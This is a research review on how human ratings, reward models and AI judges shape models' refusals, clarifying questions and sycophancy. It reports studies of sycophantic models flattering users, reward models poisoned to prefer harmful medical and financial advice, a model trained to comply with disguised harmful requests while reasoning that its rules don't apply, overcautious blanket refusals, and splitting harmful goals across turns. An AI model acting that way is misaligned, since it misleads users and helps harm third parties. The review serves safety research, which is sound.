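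The behaviour of trained models offers only indirect evidence. If raters undervalue questions, preference training should make models ask fewer of them. Consistent with this, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that a model clarified or followed up less often after preference training than the same model did after supervised training alone.

Accounts of newer models conflict. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that clarifying questions are still rare in practice, while *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants increasingly ask them. Even a clear increase wouldn't prove that raters were giving more weight to the rest of the conversation, because developers can also teach models to ask such questions with written examples or instructions.

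In an experiment with 180 people making everyday decisions, Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions made users feel better understood and more satisfied. So people may well value a question once they have seen where it leads. But those users also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more unchanged, including wrong ones. If a developer used their satisfaction as the reward, the model would be rewarded for asking questions partly because users had not checked its answers carefully.

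On this evidence, chat raters probably think ahead to some extent, and do it worst when the outcome depends on facts that only the user or the model has. These are exactly the cases where a clarifying question is useful. None of these studies directly measures how far ahead people look when they compare two chat replies, so the argument from Knox and colleagues may apply to chat, but this has not been established.

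### Histories from another policy

Single-turn training has another problem that even perfect raters wouldn't solve. As Gao and colleagues explain, another model, or an older version of the policy, wrote the earlier replies in each stored chat. In use, the policy has to continue from its own replies. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

Suppose the model in the stored chats always stated its assumptions, as in "This menu assumes that nobody is vegetarian," but the new policy doesn't. In training, the policy learns from histories where the assumption is stated, so the user corrects it early and the fix is easy. In use, the policy makes the same assumption without stating it, and the user doesn't notice until after buying lamb. The policy was never trained to recover from that situation. Training also never made the policy's own first reply less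 likely because of the trouble it caused later, since the first reply in the stored chat came from the other model.

Such problems can build up over a long chat. If each reply had a 5% chance of taking the conversation somewhere unlike the training data, the chance of this happening at least once in ten replies would be about 40%. Gao and colleagues compare this to a known weakness of imitation learning, where a system that copies an expert gets into situations the expert never faced. They think covariate shift helps to explain why models have struggled to ask for missing information and to correct their own mistakes. Short-sighted ratings would also explain the lack of questions, so we can't tell the two causes apart from that alone.

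The mismatch is smaller when the new policy resembles the model that wrote the histories. Developers can narrow it by collecting fresh conversations from the updated model, as Anthropic did for its last batch of comparisons. Ratings can also become outdated, because a rater who thinks ahead is predicting how the current model will behave. If later training makes the model much better at using the answers it gets, clarifying questions become more valuable, but the old comparisons still penalise them.

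The histories and the objective need separate fixes. A developer can let the current policy write its own side of each conversation and still reward only the next reply. This removes the mismatch but still relies on raters to foresee how that reply will affect the rest of the conversation. Scoring whole conversations written by other models takes later consequences into account, but it doesn't train the policy on conversations that contain its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues' REFUEL algorithm addresses both problems by generating new conversations with the current policy in each round and scoring them at the end.

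## How people, reward models and AI judges rate help with harmful requests

A rater judging help with a harmful request has to look even further ahead, because the harm usually happens after the conversation, to someone who wasn't part of it. A rater who considers only how well a reply serves the user could easily prefer good advice on committing fraud to a refusal.

Whether preference data favour harmful compliance depends partly on who or what rates the replies. The rater may be a person, a reward model trained on people's choices, or an AI judge, which is a general chat model prompted to pick the better reply. Researchers have found that these raters score refusals differently.

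### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

The largest body of evidence on human ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, where the person who wrote the prompt also votes on the replies. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from the site. He excluded conversations with more than one exchange, about 14% of the dataset, partly because users might have spent the later messages trying to get round a model's safeguards. The results therefore cover only first replies.

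Pasch classified replies by whether they declined and why. An ethical refusal cites law, morality or safety, while a technical refusal cites a limit of the model, such as having no access to live prices. A reply that declines but suggests an alternative still counts as a refusal. A reply that raises a concern and then answers at least part of the question counts as a disclaimer. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. The small model was right on 88% of the labelled replies held back for testing.

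| Type of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time and a technical refusal 13%. Models that refuse more often may also be worse in general, so Pasch adjusted for which models wrote the two replies, as well as for the replies' length and how closely they matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

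Much of the Arena voters' penalty for ethical refusals is probably a reaction to overcautious models, so it doesn't show that voters want help with serious harm. OpenAI's moderation tool, which Pasch used to identify sensitive prompts, flagged only 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. The others included requests for light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

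Voters chose refusals somewhat more often when the prompt had been flagged (11% of the time) than when it had not (7%). The rate was 15% for prompts about illegal activity, 5% for sexual or violent content, and 17% for hate speech, although there were only 41 hate speech cases. Even on illegal activity, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won.

Something other than approval may also explain part of this improvement. On prompts about illegal activity, 51% of votes on ethical refusals were ties, compared with 38% on unflagged prompts. The other model was probably more likely to refuse these requests too, and voters would then have had no answer to prefer. Pasch's breakdown by topic doesn't separate the cases where both models refused.

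Some of the penalty comes from not getting an answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals to harmless factual questions. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 when the system refused 2 of 18 questions, but made no significant difference when it refused 4.

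Ethical refusals on Arena did worse than technical ones, so voters seem to dislike the moral reason as well as the missing answer. Pasch suggests that a moral reason can feel like a judgement of the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most of the models it tested still justify their refusals on ethical grounds.

Users' dislike of refusals also has commercial consequences. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model how people choose between chatbots. They found that strict refusal policies at proprietary developers let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts.

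### When the user means harm

An Arena vote doesn't show why the person asked. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned motives to their participants. In one case, the participant asked which documents someone needs to prove their identity, playing either a notary preparing for a signing or someone planning identity theft. The question was worded the same either way.

GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance: a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without the specific detail needed to act) and full compliance. The 480 participants each rated eight replies, giving 3,840 ratings. For some participants, the chatbot fully answered the benign requests and gave one of the other four replies to the malicious ones. For the rest, it fully answered the malicious requests and gave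 one of the other four replies to the benign ones.

Full compliance got the best ratings. The table shows how far the other replies differed from it on a seven-point scale:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with reasons | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |

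The motive had little effect, even on ethical judgements. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the motive explained 0.04%. Adding up the paper's regression coefficients shows that participants rated full compliance about 3.9 points more satisfying than a direct refusal when the motive was benign, and about 3 points more when it was malicious. Participants with a malicious motive also rated full compliance about 1.7 points more ethically appropriate than a direct refusal.

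The experiment can't establish Zheng and colleagues' further conclusion that people react worse to refusals when they have a malicious motive. The regression includes a term for whether the reply suited the motive, but the motive and the type of reply fully determine that, so the separate effects have no unique estimates. In the combined figures, participants were less dissatisfied with a direct refusal when they had a malicious motive.

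The main result also has limits. The researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in role, and people pretending to plan identity theft have no real victim to consider. The questions were neutral and the researchers screened every reply for harmful content, so full compliance with the would-be identity thief meant an ordinary answer about identity documents. The study shows that people rate a reply mainly by whether it answers the question, but it doesn't show that they would approve of instructions for a serious crime. All the participants lived in the United States, and each exchange consisted of one question and one reply, so the study didn't test conversations in which bad intentions emerge gradually.

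People minded partial compliance much less than any outright refusal, but this may be partly because they didn't notice what was missing. The partial answers in this experiment never admitted to holding anything back, and the researchers describe them as creating an "illusion of compliance". Participants rated them only 1.3 points less compliant than full answers, while they rated direct refusals 4.2 points less compliant. People might mind a partial answer more if it said which details it was leaving out.

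Raters tend to prefer specific, usable answers, which is a problem for developers because those qualities also make help with a harmful request more dangerous.

### Replies that agree with the user

A model can also disappoint users by telling them they are wrong. The tendency to avoid this by agreeing or flattering is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) traced it partly to preference data. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then tested how well these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices.

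Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to win.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. They compared corrections with persuasive replies that agreed with the user's mistake, choosing each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were crowdworkers who had not stated the mistaken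 belief themselves and couldn't look anything up.

Later work suggests that the bias in preference data is smaller than this history might imply and depends heavily on how developers collect the data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena's, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

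When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points on Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. One possible reason is that Arena voters are judging replies to their own claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an Arena voter may pick a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. If the same is true of harmful requests, Arena voters could penalise refusals more than annotators of a developer's own data do.

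Live experiments confirm that people tend to like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Half of them had discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight exchanges, so the preference isn't limited to single replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

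Making a chatbot even more agreeable may not improve its ratings, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave nearly 400 people one of four versions of the same model for discussing policy or improving an email. People found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary model. But the two versions instructed to be sycophantic were rated no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Only about 50 people used each version for each task, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

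These studies measured agreement, and agreeing with a mistaken opinion is very different from explaining how to commit a crime. But they are relevant because an ethical refusal also contradicts the user, by implying that the request was wrong. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that people penalise contradiction more clearly than they reward extra flattery, which fits the poor ratings for ethical refusals.

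### Reward models

Published reward models don't consistently give refusals low scores regardless of motive, as they would if they simply copied people's choices. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models that ranked well on RewardBench, along with GPT-4o as an AI judge scoring from −3 to 3. Each model scored the five types of reply with no motive, a benign motive and a malicious motive.

On the neutral questions, the motive affected most of these scorers' ratings much more than it affected people's. The scorers favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct refusals and refusals with reasons when it was malicious. A reward model can therefore detect a reason to refuse when the text contains one, but real users with bad intentions have little incentive to state them.

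The researchers also used 440 questions that sounded harmful but could be harmless in the right context. Two of the reward models, QRM-Gemma and tulu, ranked full compliance first even when the motive was malicious, while the others ranked it lower. A developer using either of these two could therefore reward an answer that another reward model would have marked down, even with the same policy and prompts.

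It isn't clear how dangerous those top-ranked answers were. GPT-4o wrote the full answers under instructions to maintain ethical standards, so it may have left out the most dangerous details. The reward models were also public and had at most 27 billion parameters, and leading companies may use very different ones.

People liked partial compliance more than any other kind of refusal, but the scorers also often rated it lowest, and several ranked a direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues think this partly explains why chat models seldom use partial compliance.

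### AI judges

AI judges also rate ethical refusals more favorably than people do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among people.

Those figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. Leaving ties out gives a fairer comparison:

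| Share of decisive votes won | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

AI judges penalised ethical refusals less than people did but treated technical refusals similarly, so they don't generally favour replies that decline. After adjusting for length and similarity to the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 32 points with people, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points respectively. People therefore penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges did the reverse.

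Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and suggests that developers have trained these models to value safe behaviour, so they rate it highly in other models' replies. The study didn't test this explanation. The difference might also arise because the human voters had asked the questions and wanted answers, whereas the AI judges were rating replies to someone else's questions. People might rate refusals more favourably too if they hadn't made the request, which could be tested by having them judge refusals of other people's requests.

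The AI judges also rated ethical refusals below answers more often than above them. That may be reasonable, because many of the refused prompts were harmless. Pasch takes no position on whether people or AI judges have the better standard.

A developer who checks only how often an AI judge agrees with people overall could miss this difference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But ethical refusals made up less than 3% of the replies in Pasch's data, so a judge could disagree with people about most of them and still have a high overall rate of agreement.

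Developers can combine human and AI judges. According to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. With this split, what the model learns about refusing depends partly on which requests the developer sends to people and which to the AI.

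## How preference training changes compliance with harmful requests

People tend to rate refusals poorly, but the developer decides how to use those ratings. When red-teamers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* chose the more harmful reply, Anthropic trained the reward model to score that reply lower, whereas in helpfulness chats it trained the model to score the chosen reply higher. The trained model's behaviour therefore depends on the instructions, the mix of data and the reward as well as on raters' preference for compliance.

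### Helpfulness data alone

Bai and colleagues trained some models only on helpfulness comparisons and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The helpfulness-only models were "far easier to red-team". Models trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful. Crowdworkers preferred the final version's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although nobody was trying to provoke the model in that comparison.

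The reward models help to explain the difference. The researchers built training sets of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. On red-teaming pairs, the reward model trained only on helpfulness picked the less harmful reply significantly less often than the 50% expected by chance, so it had learned to favor the more harmful one. This is probably because, when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the more helpful reply is often the more harmful one. Similarly, the model trained only on harmlessness scored below chance on helpfulness pairs.

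Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned to judge both qualities, and large models did this best. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones and can then score each kind differently.

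Earlier in the project, pushing too hard on harmlessness led many of the policies to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem and required no new judgements from crowdworkers.

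### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anthropic's experiments used paid crowdworkers with set tasks. OpenAI has described what happened when it gave more weight to feedback from ordinary users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

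According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

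A thumbs-up records what a user thought of one reply at the time. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

This is good evidence that user approval can change a deployed model in ways its developer didn't intend, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. User approval misled the company in its launch decision too. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the positive signals.

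The episode provides little evidence about compliance with malicious requests. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the update presumably passed them. A model may therefore become much more eager to please without becoming noticeably worse at refusing plainly harmful requests.

### Sycophancy and refusal

Wang, Zou and Wu (September 2026) looked at this connection more directly in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, using three open Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer.

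They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some versions, they boosted the sycophancy feature throughout training. Because the boost already pushed the model towards sycophantic answers, training did less to make the model sycophantic. Once the researchers removed the boost, these versions were less sycophantic than versions trained on the same answers without the boost.

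In the largest model, the boost lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points, but the refusal rate on 296 clearly harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. Refusals fell slightly in the middle model. Reversing the boost to make the models more sycophantic again changed refusal rates little. Boosting random features sometimes raised refusals at least as much as boosting the sycophancy feature did.

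The results were different when the user pressed for an answer. Wang and colleagues added a short passage to each harmful request that appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and told the model to answer directly. The table shows changes in the refusal rate under this pressure, in percentage points:

| Model size | Ordinary sycophancy training, compared with the original model | Training with the boost, compared with ordinary sycophancy training |
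|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| 9 billion | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| 35 billion | −27.7 | +26.4 |

Learning to please users made all three models give in more often, and limiting that learning restored much or all of the lost resistance. This test used stronger boosts, and the revised settings are described as exploratory. Even so, the largest model's gain was 4.9 times as large under pressure as on the same requests without it. Recognising a harmful request and continuing to refuse when the user insists seem to be partly separate abilities, and sycophancy mainly affects the second.

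These models learned from written answers, not from preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how much sycophancy a given set of ratings would produce. It also put the pressure in the same message as the request, so it doesn't show what happens when a user keeps pressing over several turns.

### Labels that favour harmful advice

Preference training can lead to harmful compliance indirectly, through sycophancy, or more directly, when harmful replies are labeled as better. Puri and Prakash (October 2026) tested the direct route in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, using two strong open reward models whose developers had trained them on 26 million curated preference pairs. They added 1,000 pairs from one field, either medicine or finance, and marked the harmful advice as better. In one pair, a parent described a two-year-old's first seizure. The preferred reply said there was usually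 no need to rush to an emergency department, while the rejected reply said a doctor should see the child that day.

The researchers tested the reward models on new pairs of replies, one sound and one harmful, which a different AI model had written across eight fields. Before the extra training, the reward model built on Llama scored the sound advice higher in every pair. After training on medical pairs, it scored the harmful advice higher in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven fields, and after training on financial pairs, it did so in 97.3%. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the politer one was labeled as better. That copy preferred harmful advice only 9.5% of the time.

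A developer running a standard check could easily miss the change. On RewardBench 2, the altered reward models' overall scores fell from 83.8% to about 79%, still above that of the unaltered reward model built on Qwen. They lost 6.6 and 11.0 points on the benchmark's safety questions but still got most of them right. They had therefore learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. On pairs of replies to broad, open-ended questions, they favoured the harmful reply only 17% and 37% of the time.

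Chat models trained on the same pairs changed less. Puri and Prakash measured how often a model assigned the harmful reply a higher probability than the sound one, after adjusting for length. DPO training on the pairs raised this figure from 24.8% to about 70% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 22.5% to about 30% for Qwen3 8B. Probabilities and reward scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. The DPO-trained models gave no clearly misaligned answers in 800 attempts at open-ended questions.

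The study concerns bad advice to people who wanted good advice, which differs from complying with a malicious user's request. Puri and Prakash also didn't train a chat model against the altered reward models, so they don't show whether a chat model would learn the reversed preferences.

### Rewarding harmful help directly

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger examined the later step, from reward to policy. They used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for helping with harmful requests only when they came in a particular disguised format, and penalised it for helping with the same kind of request in plain words. An AI judge supplied the reward, so the experiment used no preference data.

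After 60 training steps, the share of seriously harmful answers to new requests in the disguised format had risen from 8% to 82%. It rose somewhat for one other disguise and barely at all for plain requests. The spread was limited partly because the experiment's penalty taught the model to keep refusing plain requests. A reward without the penalty could spread compliance further. Outside chat, in a separate test of AI agents, every model took harmful actions more often after the training.

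The researchers also tried to make the model more resistant beforehand by training versions of it to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. This slowed the change but didn't prevent it. After 60 steps, these versions gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, and after 120 steps they did so almost as often as the ordinary model. When the researchers kept rewarding rule-following on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. The slowdown was about the same without the rule against harm, so that rule can't have been the specific cause.

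The rules did change the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the rule-trained models wrote an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Khursheed and colleagues call their reward "very contrived", and a developer would be unlikely to adopt it on purpose. The experiment shows that a consistent reward can overcome a model's earlier training against harm, but it covers only one fairly small model and doesn't show how often real rewards have this effect by accident.

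### Preference training that favours refusal

Preference training can also stop ordinary helpfulness from turning into harmful compliance. Dai and Patel published evidence of this in June 2026 in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They filled a conversation's history with examples of the assistant complying with some harmless and some harmful requests, then ended it with one of 1,404 new harmful requests. If a model treats past compliance as a general instruction to comply, even the harmless examples should make it more likely to help with the final request.

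They fitted the results with this formula:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ log(harmless examples + 1)

A positive β₂ means that harmless examples increase harmful compliance, and a negative one means that they reduce it. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, have released versions from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when β₂ changed:

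| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | β₂ | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | +0.092 | More harmful compliance |
| After DPO | −0.011 | None detected |
| After further reinforcement learning | −0.012 | None detected |

With natural logarithms, a value of +0.092 means that going from 0 to 32 harmless examples raises the odds of harmful compliance by roughly 40%. That effect disappeared after preference training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a computer can check, lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged.

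Examples of ordinary helpfulness made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests when it had only been trained to imitate good answers, but not after preference training with DPO. This is nearly the opposite of what one would fear from raters who like compliance. However, harmful examples still increased compliance after DPO.

The effect of harmless examples varied among finished models from other developers. The formula implies that 32 of them roughly halve the odds of harmful compliance for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B but slightly raise the odds for gpt-oss-20b. Dai and Patel could compare training stages only within the OLMo family, so it isn't clear that preference training has the same effect in other model families.

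Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, reported a related change in September. The test uses an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, the model must do. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Nothing in the message makes heads or tails more likely, so a neutral predictor should give the harmless task a 50% chance.

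Across 400 variations, models that had received only pretraining gave the result that led to the harmless task close to a 50% chance. Most chat models favoured that result, and the effect generally grew with model size. Llama 3.1 8B gave it about a 54% chance, and Qwen 2.5 14B about 83%. The chat models' training had covered only the assistant's words, but their preference for harmless tasks also affected what they expected the user to write.

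Nguyen considered whether the bias in the coin test came from what the models learned about users in safety training. But that training data contains many harmful requests, which should make a model expect more harm from users, not less. The harmful tasks that a model most disliked when asked directly also tended to produce the largest bias, which supports the view that the bias comes from the assistant's own preferences.

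In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was absent after supervised training and appeared at the DPO stage, where Dai and Patel also saw harmless examples lose their effect. OLMo 3 32B Think, a sister model built for long reasoning, also went through DPO but never developed the bias. The Instruct model's preference pairs ranked chat replies, while the Think model's pairs contrasted the outputs of a strong and a weak reasoner on reasoning tasks. This suggests that the content of the preferences caused the bias, although the two models may differ in other ways too.

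The bias was also easy to change with training. Public versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to give reckless financial or sports advice were biased towards the harmful task instead. Similar training reduced the bias in larger Qwen models but didn't reverse it. Nguyen measured predictions about a coin rather than compliance, so a strong bias doesn't prove that a model will refuse harmful requests.

### What decides the direction

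These results suggest that preference training can either increase or reduce compliance with harmful requests. DPO on ordinary chat comparisons coincided with a preference for harmless tasks in OLMo, while DPO on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful advice made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined towards such advice. The effect depends on which replies to harmful requests the developer marks as better and how much those comparisons count in training.

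The best evidence that normal development could make models more likely to comply with harmful requests comes from training on helpfulness data alone, because Anthropic traced the effect from the comparisons to the trained models. Directly rewarding harmful help has a stronger effect, but developers are less likely to do it. Training on comparisons that favor the less harmful reply makes models more likely to refuse, and relying on these comparisons too heavily also leads to needless refusals.

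Training on thumbs-up data pushes a model towards agreement, which probably weakens refusals most when a user insists, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a measurement of that effect. Training could also weaken refusals directly if a developer used users' ratings of replies to harmful requests as a reward without correcting for users' dislike of refusals. None of these experiments trained a model that way, so they can't show how large the effect would be.

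## Why safe replies do not add up to a safe conversation

Most of the experiments on harmful requests put the harm in a single message, where a rater or reward model could detect it. But a user can spread a harmful goal over several ordinary requests. In September 2026, Anthropic described new tests for this in the system card (a safety report published with a release) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In these tests, a simulated user works on a covert influence campaign and gradually reveals the deception. Many of the requests look like office work, such as editing copy, classifying posts, structuring data or debugging code.

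Suppose a user asks a model for help with four tasks, and a judge scores each reply between 0 and 1. The model edits a short post about a local issue (0.8), sorts some comments by opinion (0.8), puts a list of names and biographies into a table (0.9) and fixes a bug in a script (0.8). All four replies are competent, and in most chats they would be harmless. But during the conversation the user has mentioned that the people in the table don't exist and that the script will post in their names. The replies average more than 0.8 even though together they have helped the user set up a network of fake citizens.

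### What a judge could notice

A judge given the conversation history could score the bug fix lower, because the user has revealed the purpose by then. If training still rewards the fix, the cause could be the judge's input, its training data, or how much of the conversation the reward covers.

In the standard setup, the reward model receives the whole chat, so it lacks context mainly when the user splits the tasks between separate chats. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the worrying pattern can appear across several conversations as well as within a long one.

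A judge that reads the whole conversation can still score the final reply wrongly. A reward model learns to penalise a routine-looking bug fix only if its comparisons include replies that look routine but are worse because of what came before. A dataset made up mostly of single exchanges can't teach this. The policy also needs practice on such histories to learn when to stop helping.

Even if the judge scores the last reply correctly, it matters whether the reward covers one reply or the whole conversation. Suppose the judge gives the bug fix 0.1 and a polite refusal 0.9. Single-turn training then teaches the model to refuse the fourth task, but it doesn't discourage the first three replies, because each scored well when the model wrote it. If the reward covered the whole conversation, the bad outcome would count against all four replies.

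Judging a longer span might not change the first reply much, and perhaps it shouldn't. Suppose one in a thousand users who ask for the first task has a harmful goal, and that helping is worth 1 with an honest user and −100 with a dishonest one. The average value of helping is then about 0.9, against 0 for refusing, so the model should help. A longer span could matter more in the middle of the chat. Asking who the people in the table are barely inconveniences an honest user and could expose the fakes before the model works on the script.

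### What a low training loss can't guarantee

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, worked out what safety training on single requests can guarantee about a conversation. Their training data pair each harmful request with a safe reply and an unsafe one, and the loss measures how strongly the model favours the safe reply. They measure danger as the expected number of unsafe replies when an attacker talks to the model for T turns. A turn here means a user message and the reply to it:

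trajectory risk = P(reply 1 is unsafe) + P(reply 2 is unsafe) + … + P(reply T is unsafe)

Two models can provably have exactly the same loss while their trajectory risks differ by T, the number of turns, which is the largest possible difference. With that difference over 20 turns, one model would give no unsafe replies and the other would give 20.

The proof relies on the training set being finite. An attacker can therefore open with a message longer than any request in the set. Every later history contains that message, so the conversation never matches anything in training. The loss depends only on how the model answers the training requests, so two models that answer those requests identically have the same loss, even if one always answers safely everywhere else and the other always answers unsafely.

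No real model behaves like the second one. Neural networks usually carry over some of what they learn to similar inputs, and a model that refuses a request made in one sentence will often refuse the same request made in three. The result means that the loss alone can't guarantee a safe conversation, not that a trained model will fail.

The proof also doesn't show that judging one reply at a time is at fault. It works when T is 1, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a safe answer even to one new message. It also works for training on complete conversations, because any collection of conversations is finite too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result applies to their own method.

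They also show that a model can strongly prefer a safe reply and still be likely to finish an unsafe one once it has started. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an unsafe reply starts with a token that the model initially produces half the time. If training cuts this to 1% and changes nothing else, the whole reply becomes 50 times less likely and the loss improves. But if something gets the model past the first token, the rest of the reply is as likely as before. Li and colleagues note that earlier research traced part of safety training's weakness to its concentration on the first few tokens of a reply.

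Trajectory risk counts unsafe replies, so it can miss harm spread over replies that are each acceptable. If none of the four replies in the influence campaign meets the definition of "unsafe" given its history, the trajectory risk is zero, although the user got what they wanted. Harm of this kind is a different problem from a model eventually giving a plainly unacceptable reply. Most of the available measurements concern the latter.

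### A small risk repeated

Even if the risk per reply never rises, a long conversation gives it more chances to occur. Li and colleagues prove that if the chance of an unsafe reply is at least p at each turn, given that none has occurred yet, then:

P(at least one unsafe reply in T turns) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^T

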